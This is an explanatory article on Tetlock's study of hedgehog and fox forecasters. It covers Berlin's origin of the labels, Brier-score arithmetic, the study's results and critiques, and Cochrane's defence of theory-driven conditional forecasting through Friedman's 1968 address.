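# Hedgehog and fox forecasting styles in expert political judgment

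## Where the fox and the hedgehog come from, and how forecasts are scored

Hedgehogs and foxes are two types of thinker, and the names now also describe two styles of forecasting. A hedgehog explains most events by one big theory and applies it confidently across many cases. A fox draws on many partial ideas and sources, qualifies conclusions and revises them readily. The labels come from a line of Greek verse that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous in an essay on Tolstoy. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, used them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long study of experts' probability forecasts in which foxes did better than hedgehogs.

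### From Archilochus to Berlin

The fox and the hedgehog come from a surviving fragment by Archilochus, a poet of the seventh century BC: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Nobody is sure what it meant. Berlin, in *The Hedgehog and the Fox*, granted that it might simply be a remark about animals, meaning that the hedgehog's spines are enough to defeat all the fox's tricks.

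Berlin, whose essay came out as a book in 1953, preferred a figurative reading. Hedgehogs relate everything to "a single central vision", a system or principle that gives meaning to all they think and say. Foxes "pursue many ends, often unrelated and even contradictory", without fitting their experiences into one scheme. Berlin put Dante, Plato, Hegel and Dostoevsky among the hedgehogs, and Shakespeare, Aristotle, Montaigne and Pushkin among the foxes. He wrote that the hedgehogs fit the label "in varying degrees" and warned that the division becomes absurd if pressed, though he thought it a fair starting point for investigation. He later described it as an "enjoyable intellectual game", as quoted in Frost (2025), *Isaiah Berlin’s Hedgehogs and Foxes*, and added that people had taken it seriously.

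Berlin used the two types to explain Tolstoy, who fits neither comfortably. He hypothesized that Tolstoy "was by nature a fox, but believed in being a hedgehog", and that this conflict between his gifts and his convictions led him to misread his own achievement. This has some bearing on forecasting, because researchers usually identify foxes by asking people about themselves. On Berlin's account, Tolstoy would have wrongly described himself as a hedgehog.

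### Tetlock's scale

Berlin sorted writers such as Dante and Shakespeare into hedgehogs and foxes without a test, and their work can't be compared for accuracy. Tetlock wanted to know whether experts who think differently also predict differently, so he needed to score each expert's style numerically.

Tetlock used a questionnaire to measure how fox-like or hedgehog-like experts were. *Quiz*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces its thirteen items. One summarises Berlin's distinction and asks respondents to place themselves on it. Some are about politics, such as whether it is "more cloudlike than clocklike", meaning unpredictable by nature rather than predictable to anyone who knows enough. The rest are about habits of mind, such as whether respondents dislike questions that have many possible answers, make important decisions quickly, or can usually see how both sides in a conflict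 could be right. Tetlock weighted the items by factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding which answers tend to go together. The blog post rescales his weights to whole numbers. Identifying as a fox adds 7 points, disliking questions with many answers subtracts 6, and often seeing a confusing number of options adds only 1. Totals range from −54, the hedgehog end, to 54, the fox end.

The scale from hedgehog to fox is a continuum. Leon Hadar describes it that way in The National Interest's *Outfoxing the Pundits*, with a prototype of each style at either end. The blogger who built the quiz scored −7, "weakly Hedgehog" according to a follow-up post, *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Someone who scored 7 would count as a fox but have much more in common with that blogger than with anyone who scored 50. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), by the journalist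 Dan Gardner and Tetlock, describes two overlapping but statistically distinguishable groups. "Hedgehogs" in a statement of the results therefore means people nearer the hedgehog end of the scale.

According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, Tetlock looked at experts' backgrounds, the content of their beliefs and their styles of reasoning, and the distinction between foxes and hedgehogs came out of the data. He had not started out convinced that Berlin's types would be what mattered. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues point out that his scale draws on the need for closure, which combines a wish to reach conclusions quickly with a dislike of ambiguity, and on a taste for parsimony in explaining politics. In their own research on a large forecasting tournament, they asked participants a single question with a five-point answer, so "fox" may not mean quite the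 same thing from one study to another.

### What makes a probability forecast good

Experts often make predictions that nobody can score, because a warning without a date or a number fits almost any outcome. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, defended his analysts before a House committee. As Gardner and Tetlock recount, the analysts had often said that Tunisia, Egypt and other countries contained forces that could produce unrest. But those forces had been there for years, even decades.

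A probability forecast attaches a number to an outcome that observers can check by a set date. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues analysed, one question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. Another was whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, which the organisers defined in advance as at least 20 infected people and five casualties.

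Even then, one forecast proves little. If a forecaster's 70% estimates are accurate, the events should still fail to happen three times in ten. Judging the forecaster takes many forecasts, and there are two separate things to look for in them.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% probability. If about 70 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level; if only 55 happen, the forecaster is overconfident. Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters, along with professional bridge players, among the best calibrated professionals researchers have studied, and credit their habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear feedback.

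Discrimination is a forecaster's ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Someone who lives where it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the reverse case, a forecaster who assigns 60% to every event that then happens and 40% to every event that does not. This forecaster has perfect discrimination but poor calibration, because the events given 60% happen every time.

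The rain forecaster is relying on a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. If 10 of 50 comparable governments fell within a year of losing a major vote, the base rate is 20%, and a forecast for the next such government can start there. A base rate also helps when no list of similar cases is available. One tournament question was whether Brent crude would pass $115 a barrel by a given date. Mellers and colleagues note that the answer depended partly on how far the price then was from $115 and how often it had moved that much over the same length of time. Choosing the comparison is the hard part, because governments that lost a vote, governments in that region and governments in recession may all have different base rates, and the same government can belong to all three groups.

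### The Brier score

Meteorologists faced the problem of scoring forecasts long before political scientists did. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that the subject had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because nobody could agree on a scale for rating forecasts. He proposed the measure now called the Brier score.

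The Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for every other. Lower scores are better. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a 75% forecast of "yes" on a yes-or-no question where the answer is yes. The gap on "yes" is 1 − 0.75 and the gap on "no" is 0 − 0.25, so the score is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. If the answer had been no, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. The method also works for questions with more options. A forecaster who gives three candidates 60%, 30% and 10% scores 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26 if the favourite wins.

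Brier scores here run from 0, the best possible score, to 2, the worst. Many authors count only the gap between forecast and outcome for "yes", which halves every score on a yes-or-no question and gives a scale from 0 to 1, so comparing scores across publications requires checking which version each one uses.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
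| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 1.805 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

Suppose two forecasters answer the same long series of questions and always favour the same outcome, but one always gives it a 95% chance and the other 70%. If the favoured outcome happens 70% of the time, the bolder forecaster averages 0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 1.805 = 0.545, and the more cautious one averages 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42, which is better (lower scores are better). If it happens 90% of the time, the bolder forecaster does better, averaging 0.185 against 0.26.

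Some algebra shows where the advantage changes hands. Write p for the stated probability and q for the true one. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the long-run average on the 0 to 1 scale as p² − 2pq + q. Doubling that and rearranging it gives

2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q).

The first part grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability. The second part depends only on how uncertain the event is, so no forecaster can reduce it. The forecaster closer to the true probability therefore has the better average score. A forecaster who says 95% does better than one who says 70% only when right more than 82.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts, where both average 0.32. Compared with saying 70%, saying 95% improves the score by 0.175 with each hit and worsens it by 0.825 with each miss, so it takes nearly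 five hits to make up for one miss.

The formula also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect the best score by saying 70%, and worsens the expected score by 0.125 by saying 95% to sound authoritative. This matters more for hedgehogs, whom Gardner and Tetlock describe as far more likely than foxes to call something "certain" or "impossible". Boldness is not a fault in itself, since a forecaster who says 95% and is right 95 times in a hundred will comfortably beat a more timid rival.

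A Brier score on its own can mislead, however. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.02 to the average, while a change in the questions can matter far more: a forecaster who gives the exact probabilities averages 0.18 on events with a 10% chance and 0.32 on events with a 20% chance. Hoessly therefore warns against ranking forecasters who faced different cases, and against taking a low score as proof of good calibration. A forecaster who always gives 10% to events that happen 2% of the time averages about 0.05, which looks superb even though the forecasts are five times too high, whereas a perfectly calibrated forecaster of coin tosses averages 0.5. Participants in the tournament chose which questions to answer and could have improved their scores by picking easy ones, so Mellers and colleagues compared each forecaster with others on the same question.

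### Deep models and weak cues

The 95% and 70% forecasters differ in confidence, but thinking style also covers how forecasters arrive at their numbers. In a 2009 essay that Frost quotes, Tetlock described hedgehogs as experts who hold a single big idea and deduce the probable course of events from it in few steps. His examples include class struggle for Marxists, self-correcting markets for libertarians and the balance of power for realists. Below, "deep model" means one causal theory or one close analogy from which a forecaster derives a forecast. An analyst using a theory might hold that governments fall when the army deserts them, and predict a government's survival from the loyalty of its generals. An analyst using an analogy might predict the same government's collapse because its situation looks like East Germany's in 1989.

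A weak cue is a consideration that shifts the odds a little but would not settle the question alone. When forecasting whether a government will fall, weak cues might include a rise in bread prices, an old president or a minister's resignation. If the base rate for a government's fall is 20%, or odds of one to four, and a resignation multiplies those odds by 1.5, the probability rises to about 27%.

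The distinction between hedgehogs and foxes, which describes people, only partly matches the distinction between deep models and weak cues, which describes ways of reasoning. A hedgehog may cite dozens of facts but interpret them all through the same theory, and a fox may take a theory seriously but treat it as one consideration among several. According to *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, the summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), the smartest foxes pick fragments of ideas from the whole range of hedgehogs, so they rely on hedgehogs for some of their ideas.

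People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence face the same choice. They can reason from a deep model, such as a single causal argument about what very capable systems will do or a close analogy with an earlier technology, or they can add up many weak cues. Does a finding about political experts give them a reason to prefer the weak cues, when some of the outcomes are far off and have no close precedent?

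## The case for the fox: Tetlock's study of expert predictions

Tetlock recalled in an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that he ran his first forecasting exercises in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union. He collected predictions until 2003. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of the resulting book, he sets two tests for good judgment. Experts' beliefs should match what happens in the world, and experts should reason properly, which means holding beliefs that are consistent with one another and revising them when new evidence comes in.

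### The experts and the questions

Tetlock recruited 284 experts who commented or advised on politics and the economy as part of their work, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). These economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists took part anonymously. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who builds forecasting models, complains in *Judging Judgment* (2010) that Tetlock selected people more for their knowledge of facts than for their command of theory and methods.

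A typical question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. GDP growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes, so 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Tetlock asked them about subjects inside and outside their own fields. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that the main questions had horizons of one, three or five years and that only small supplementary exercises used much longer ones.

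Accounts of the study differ on how many forecasts it collected. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives 28,000 in its summary of Tetlock's talk, while Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure counts every probability separately. An expert who gave a government a 20% chance of losing ground, 50% of holding steady and 30% of gaining made one prediction but stated three probabilities. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450 predictions, or nearly 100 per expert.

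The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, says the 28,000 forecasts covered hundreds of issues. Dozens of experts must often have answered the same question, so the forecasts were not independent tests, and one surprising event could make many of them wrong at once.

Tetlock compared the experts with several competitors. One was a chance strategy, nicknamed the chimp, that gave each of the three outcomes a 33% probability. Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley represented people without special knowledge, and experts forecasting outside their own fields represented well-informed outsiders.

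The other competitors were mechanical. Base-rate rules gave each outcome a probability that matched how often it had occurred in the recent past. Extrapolation rules took each case separately and predicted more of the same. The most elaborate were generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own earlier values and the values of other quantities. A very simple model of this kind would be

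y(next year) = a + b × y(this year) + c × x(this year),

where y might be a country's growth rate and x its interest rate. A statistician chooses a, b and c to fit past data, and the formula then gives a forecast without any further judgment.

Tetlock sorted the experts by style using the thirteen-item questionnaire described earlier. Several of its more heavily weighted items measure how willing people are to keep a question open. In the rescaled version in *Quiz*, respondents lose 5 points for agreeing that people more often abandon good ideas too quickly than stick with bad ones too long. They gain 5 for being eager to consider other opinions after making up their minds. Disagreeing with an item reverses its sign. An expert who identifies as a fox (+7) and stays eager for other opinions (+5), but also thinks we are close to parsimonious explanations of politics (−5) and makes important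 decisions quickly (−4), scores only +3 on those four items.

None of the items is about left-right politics, so a Marxist and a libertarian who each explain everything by their own theory could get the same score. This let Tetlock separate how experts think from what they believe.

### How the experts scored

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives results from the book on a scale where higher is better, unlike the Brier score. The average expert scores zero.

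| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Extrapolation, cautious version | 0.035 |
| Extrapolation, aggressive version | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Base rates for the whole period, including later events | 0.00 |
| Chance | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, restrictive version | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, expansive version | −0.045 |

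Foxes beat hedgehogs by 0.04 and chance by 0.025, but the best models beat foxes by 0.055, so foxes scored closer to chance than to the best models. Hedgehogs did worse than chance, as did rules that used base rates from the recent past. Base rates did as well as the experts only when Tetlock calculated them for the whole period, which nobody could have done in advance. The study spanned the end of the Cold War, and how often things happened before then may have been a poor guide to how often they happened afterwards.

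Another measure of accuracy is the share of variance explained, or how much of the variation in outcomes the forecasts account for. A perfect forecaster would explain 100%. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* quotes Tetlock as writing that the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%, while the autoregressive models averaged 47%. The best foxes reached about 20% and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%. The gap between a typical fox and a typical hedgehog must have been smaller, since these figures come from opposite ends of the group.

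Thinking style correlated more strongly with accuracy than anything else Tetlock examined. The correlation was statistically significant at the 1% level, which means roughly that one so strong would appear less than once in a hundred times if style and accuracy were unrelated. A fluke is therefore unlikely, but the effect could still be small, and the scores are a better measure of its size. The foxes' advantage over hedgehogs was four times the average expert's advantage over chance. That ratio looks large mainly because the experts as a group did little better than chance.

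Education, years of experience, access to classified information and working at a university made no significant difference to how well experts predicted. Conservatives did as well as liberals, and foreign-policy realists as well as idealists. The Long Now Foundation says optimists and pessimists also did equally well, while *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* mentions a weak but significant effect for what Tetlock called the "doomster-boomster" dimension, which concerns faith in human potential. Moderates generally did somewhat better than extremists.

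Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in 1980, well before Tetlock's book. He reviewed about a dozen small studies of forecasting and concluded that expertise beyond a low threshold did not make people more accurate. In an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock put the threshold for politics and economics at about the level of an attentive reader of a high-quality news magazine. They judge that doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes add almost no predictive value beyond that point.

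### Own field, extreme views and fame

That average hides a difference between the two styles. Foxes predicted better in their own fields than foxes from other fields did, but hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them. If expertise helps one group and harms the other, pooling their results can show no benefit from expertise even though it affects both.

Overconfidence may explain why knowing more about a subject makes hedgehogs worse at predicting it. Kahneman, in a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, suggests that people who acquire more knowledge develop a stronger illusion of skill and become overconfident. This fits hedgehogs especially well, because someone committed to a theory can use additional facts to defend it. A specialist on the Soviet economy who believes planned economies are stable can cite more evidence for that belief than someone from another field, and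 may therefore put the Soviet economy's chance of survival at 95% instead of 70%. Outside their own subjects, hedgehogs have fewer facts to support such arguments and perhaps less pride at stake.

Similarly, extremism made little difference to accuracy among foxes, but among hedgehogs the extremists did far worse than the moderates. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports this without figures for the two groups. Extreme opinions thus seem to have done most harm when experts also derived their forecasts from them. An extremist fox, for example, can want a revolution and still think one unlikely.

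More famous experts tended to be slightly less accurate. Tetlock attributes this to what the media want. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, he imagines a producer choosing between two guests. One confidently tells a story about a coming fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia. The other describes sources of instability along with powerful forces that keep the regime in place, and thinks the status quo will probably continue. The first guest makes better television, and if producers choose guests like the first for years, well-known experts will be disproportionately hedgehogs.

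Tetlock also points out in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* that the determination to find simplicity beneath apparent complexity, which scientists value, is a disadvantage in forecasting. A physicist may be right to insist on a simple theory, but the political experts in Tetlock's study who thought this way tended to make worse predictions.

### When open-mindedness backfired

Foxes had a weakness of their own, which Tetlock found when he tried to make experts more open-minded. He asked some of them to imagine several ways the future could unfold, a technique planners often use to help people consider possibilities they would otherwise miss. One exercise was about whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. Tetlock divided the question into detailed scenarios that combined election results, the referendum outcome, economic downturns and levels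 of acrimony, instead of only asking for the probability of a break-up.

The probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes should sum to 1. The experts' probabilities did so on the simple question. After they had judged the detailed scenarios, the sum averaged 1.58 for all experts and 2.09 for foxes, Collins reports. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that did not fit their theories, so the exercise had little effect on them. Foxes took each scenario seriously and could think of reasons why it might happen.

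Requiring people to rescale their probabilities to total 100% does not correct the error. Suppose an expert starts with a 10% chance that Canada will break up and a 90% chance that it will stay together. The expert then considers five routes to a break-up, finds each plausible and gives each 10%, while leaving unity at 90%, for a total of 140%. After rescaling, the chance of a break-up is 50 ÷ 140, or about 36%, only because the expert has thought about it in more detail. Canada stayed together, so the original forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.02 and the rescaled one about 0.26. In Tetlock's exercises, this process lowered the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

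In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Gardner and Tetlock connect the problem with a well-known error. People often think a mass drowning caused by a dam collapse in California is more likely than a mass drowning in California from any cause. This is impossible, because the second includes the first. A causal story makes an event easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for probability.

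The foxes therefore failed Tetlock's second test, consistency, on a task that seemed to suit them. Their failure also shows a limit to the advice to consider many things. A rise in bread prices is evidence about whether a government will fall, and a forecaster can weigh it against other evidence. A detailed story in which bread prices rise, riots follow and the army mutinies is only one way for the government to fall. Thinking of another such story is a reason to raise the overall probability that the government will fall only if the story reveals a danger that the original estimate left out.

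In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Bayesian Investor accepts that hedgehogs are wrong more often but asks whether the correlation holds at the fox end of the scale. The scenario exercises give some reason to doubt that it does. Moving from committed hedgehog to moderate fox may bring most of the benefit, and someone who finds every possibility persuasive could do worse than someone who rejects a few too quickly.

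### Why foxes did better

Tetlock's explanation begins with overconfidence, which he told Knowledge at Wharton was the book's major finding about experts in general. When they were 90% sure of something, it happened only about 70% of the time. Hedgehogs were more confident than foxes, and Gardner and Tetlock noticed the difference in how they talked. Hedgehogs kept adding support for a conclusion and were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes often qualified their arguments with words such as "although" and "but".

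A second argument for the same conclusion should raise confidence only if it adds new evidence. If an analyst predicts that a regime will survive because its army is loyal, and moreover because the generals are rich, and moreover because the president appointed them all, the three points may amount to one reason for believing that the army is loyal. An analyst who says "however" at least has to mention contrary evidence, such as a dockworkers' strike. Collins reports Tetlock's suggestion that foxes mentally compute something like a weighted average of conflicting considerations, which pulls their forecasts away from the extremes.

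Resistance to revision was the other part of the explanation. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then determines how far they should change their minds once the result is known. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory. The theory gives a 90% chance of a coup, and its rival gives 30%. No coup occurs. The expert's confidence in the theory should fall to

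(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 36%,

a drop of about 44 percentage points. When results surprised them, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%. In this example the fox would end at about 54% and the hedgehog at 72%, still fairly sure of a theory that had just failed badly. Some hedgehogs even moved in the wrong direction and became more confident after being wrong.

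Foxes were also less prone to hindsight bias. After an event happened, many experts remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. People who misremember a bad forecast as a good one don't see a mistake to learn from.

Experts in both groups tended to ignore the chance that their own view was wrong. To allow for it, the expert in the example should have put the overall chance of a coup at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. Unless prompted, most experts instead gave the probability that followed from their own view, which here would be 90%. This is one way a deep model produces overconfidence even when people reason carefully from it.

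### Knowing more or overstating less

These findings leave open whether foxes knew more about what would happen or just exaggerated less. If hedgehogs only exaggerate, a reader could keep listening to them and discount their confidence, but that won't be enough if they also miss things.

Overconfidence alone can make a well-informed forecaster score worse than chance. On a question with three possible outcomes, assigning each a probability of one third yields a Brier score of 0.667 whatever happens, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who always declares one outcome certain and is right 60% of the time, nearly twice as often as someone picking at random, averages a worse score of 0.8. If the same forecaster gave the favourite 60% and the others 20% each, the average would be 0.56, which is better than chance, without any new knowledge.

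Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs, meaning that the probabilities they gave were closer to how often the events happened. Better calibration alone does not show that foxes knew anything hedgehogs did not.

But Collins reports that foxes were also better at discrimination, which means separating events that happened from those that didn't. Their less extreme opinions can't explain this as easily. If a hedgehog changed every 95% forecast to 70% and every 5% forecast to 30%, calibration might improve a great deal, but the forecasts would separate the events no better than before. Collins describes discrimination as rewarding forecasts close to 0 or 1, and by that measure the more modest forecasts would do worse.

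The foxes' better discrimination doesn't quite prove that they had more information. A hedgehog might say 95% everywhere, even though the hedgehog's predictions come true 90% of the time in countries with a long record of stable government and 60% of the time elsewhere. A fox with the same facts might say 90% for the stable countries and 60% for the others, and would discriminate better by noticing when the evidence was weak. The fox would have a useful sense of where the theory applies, without having read more about the countries.

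The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs of different persuasions made large errors in opposite directions, which partly cancelled out. As a group, they seem to have had about as much useful information as the foxes, but each hedgehog had a one-sided share of it and gave it too much weight.

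Both readings have some support, because foxes exaggerated less and also gave more informative probabilities. Their probabilities may have been more informative because they combined and qualified what they knew, rather than because they knew more facts. Hedgehogs' poor record in their own fields, where they knew the most facts, supports this explanation.

### Were the experts no better than chimps?

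The best-known version of Tetlock's result leaves out thinking style. The World Bank blog post *(Not) predicting the future* quotes the critic Louis Menand's conclusion that people who study the state of the world for a living "are poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys". Kahneman made a similar claim. Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for Britain to leave the European Union, cited Tetlock's book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving.

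Tetlock has rejected this version. In 2023, he and his colleagues wrote that reviewers had often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the book did not show that experts were only as accurate as dart-tossing chimps. They wrote that it showed instead that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. The specialists also had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation when predicting leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators.

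Tetlock's earlier wording probably encouraged the exaggeration. In 2011 he and Gardner called the average expert "only a bit better than the proverbial dart-throwing chimpanzee". This fairly describes scores of 0.00 and −0.01, but readers easily forget the "bit better". The popular claim is true of the hedgehogs, who did worse than chance, but wrong about experts in general and about foxes.

Tetlock's chimp baseline is also harder to beat than its name suggests. It assigns a probability of one third to each of three outcomes, which gives a Brier score of 0.667, where lower is better. A forecaster who picked one outcome at random and declared it certain would be wrong two times in three and average 1.33, twice the baseline's score, because of overconfidence.

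Caplan admires Tetlock's book but thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (Bet On It), he argues that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". One of Tetlock's rules for choosing questions was not to bother participants with "dumb questions", but Caplan replies that experts would do much better than random guessing on those. For example, an expert knows that Ireland is less likely than Pakistan to build a nuclear weapon. In Caplan's view, Tetlock left out whatever experts already agreed on and so tested them only where they were likely to do badly.

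The answer options also helped the chimp. Tetlock divided possible growth rates into three sensible ranges, so a random guess could never be absurd. As Collins points out, nobody could predict growth of a million per cent. Without these options, an expert would still have known to say something like 2%, while the chimp's random guess could have been wildly wrong.

Caplan also points to the Berkeley undergraduates, the only laypeople in the study. They did far worse than the experts and worse than chance, so the book doesn't show that ordinary people's opinions are as good as those of experts. Experts from other fields came much closer to the specialists' accuracy, but they were also highly educated people who followed public affairs.

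Caplan's argument is a convincing criticism of the chimp comparison, and it means that the study cannot show how reliable experts are across everything they know. It weakens the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs much less, because both groups answered the same kinds of question. Including many easy questions would have raised both groups' scores and probably narrowed the gap between them, since hedgehogs would also have answered those correctly. The gap the study found applies to contested questions, which are the ones people are most likely to want forecasts on.

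Caplan's criticism also does not explain why the experts did worse than the extrapolation rules. Easy questions would have helped the rules too, since the right answer to most of them is "more of the same." Collins considers the rules a fairer standard than the chimp or the undergraduates, but suggests a different excuse for the experts, which is that they had nothing at stake in the survey and probably answered many questions without much thought.

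### One method came first

Relying on one idea can't fully explain why hedgehogs forecast worse than foxes, although the result is sometimes taken to show that many ideas are better than one. The two mechanical extrapolation rules also used a single consideration, the recent history of the case at hand, and applied it to every forecast, much as a hedgehog applies a theory. Both rules did better than the average fox.

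The rules' single idea, to predict more of the same, was a good one. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect more change in the short term than there is, and such a rule always avoids that mistake. It also applies the same way in every case, while a human forecaster can be swayed by a vivid argument or decide that a case is an exception. Hedgehogs were also consistent, but many of their theories predicted dramatic change, and their confidence in those theories did not depend on how well the theories had predicted past events.

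The autoregressive models, which did best of all, are harder to classify as hedgehogs or foxes. Each is a single formal method that leaves no room for reconsideration once a statistician has fitted it. But it can also combine several variables, with weights taken from past data, which is a systematic version of what Tetlock thinks foxes do in their heads. The models' success could therefore count as evidence for using a single model or for combining many cues, depending on whether one looks at the method or its inputs. Either way, their weights had to fit past events, a constraint that the hedgehogs' theories lacked.

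This gives an expert with a favourite theory a more specific lesson than "be a fox". The expert has more reason to trust a deep model that has made many checkable predictions, with its confidence adjusted to match the results, than a theory that only seems to explain a great deal. The tested model is closer to the statistical models in Tetlock's study than to the hedgehogs.

Statistical models have weaknesses too. They need a long run of comparable figures, which exists for growth and inflation but not for the collapse of a particular alliance, and their forecasts depend on the relationships in those figures lasting. Bueno de Mesquita notes that statistical prediction tends to do badly when earlier patterns break down. In Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock cite Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on sophisticated models and nearly collapsed in 1998, when markets stopped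 behaving as they had before.

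## The case for the hedgehog: causal theory, conditional forecasts and bold predictions

Governments often change a policy to get a different result, and a statistical model fitted to earlier data may then predict poorly. Defenders of the hedgehog think a good theory is most useful in these cases, and that Tetlock's questions gave little opportunity to show this. Other critics object to his choice of participants or to how he scored rare events.

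### Forecasting the effects of a policy

The finance professor John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in Cato Unbound in 2011. Tetlock had scored unconditional forecasts, such as whether unemployment will fall next quarter. Economists spend most of their time on conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular step, such as how much GDP will rise if Congress passes a trillion-dollar stimulus. Cochrane thought asking an economist about next quarter's unemployment was about as useful as asking someone who studies the physics of tornadoes whether it will rain at the weekend.

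A correlation is enough for an unconditional forecast. The yield curve, which compares long-term with short-term interest rates, is a good predictor of recessions. But a government that altered the curve would not necessarily alter the chance of a recession, just as changing a weather forecast would not change the weather. Forecasting the effect of a policy requires some idea of what causes the correlation.

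Cochrane conceded that large economic models built on causal theory do no better than simple correlations at unconditional forecasting, because too many other shocks intervene. On conditional questions, he claimed only that economists know the direction and general effects of measures such as tariffs and minimum wages, and he admitted that quantifying those effects is much harder. He recommended hedgehog habits for conditional questions, arguing that someone who sticks to supply and demand can ignore most of the detail in a policy debate, whereas people who mix economics with sociology, psychology and Marxism end up "hopelessly muddled".

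His main example was the economist Milton Friedman's presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. According to the usual account, Keynesian economists wanted to exploit it by accepting slightly higher inflation in return for more jobs.

Friedman argued that this could only work for a while. When a central bank increases the money supply faster, spending rises. Firms hire more people, who accept the work because their wages look better than before. Once workers notice that prices are rising too, they demand higher wages, hiring becomes as expensive in real terms as it was at the start, and unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate. The bank can keep unemployment lower only by letting inflation keep accelerating.

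Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, gives the argument as an equation:

inflation = expected inflation − κ × (unemployment − natural rate),

where κ measures how strongly unemployment affects inflation. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, κ is 0.5 and the government holds unemployment at 3%. The gap of two percentage points adds one point to inflation. If people always expect 2% inflation, they get 3% every year, which many governments would consider a fair price. If they expect whatever inflation was last year, they get 3%, then 4%, 5% and 6%. When the government gives up and unemployment returns to 5%, inflation stays at 6%, and the extra jobs are gone.

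The figures available in 1968 showed little sign of this. Cochrane finds the correlation in them far stronger than the evidence for many current beliefs about monetary policy, so someone extrapolating from it would have expected it to continue. Instead, inflation rose until about 1970, and then inflation and unemployment rose together. In *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, Hall and Sargent (2017) describe how other economists at first thought that each point of expected inflation raised actual inflation by less than a point. The experience of the 1970s helped persuade them that the effect was a full point, as Friedman had said.

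The example is less convincing as a victory over foxes. The economist James Forder argues in *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* that the consensus Friedman supposedly overturned never existed, and that no American or British policymaker of the 1960s pursued inflation because of the Phillips curve. Friedman's passage about holding unemployment at 3% was hypothetical, and he mainly wanted to argue that central banks should follow fixed rules. He even acknowledged in a footnote that researchers estimating Phillips curves already found it helpful to include the rate of price change. If Forder is right, Friedman's theory was still correct, but the economists around him had not missed the point as completely as Cochrane says.

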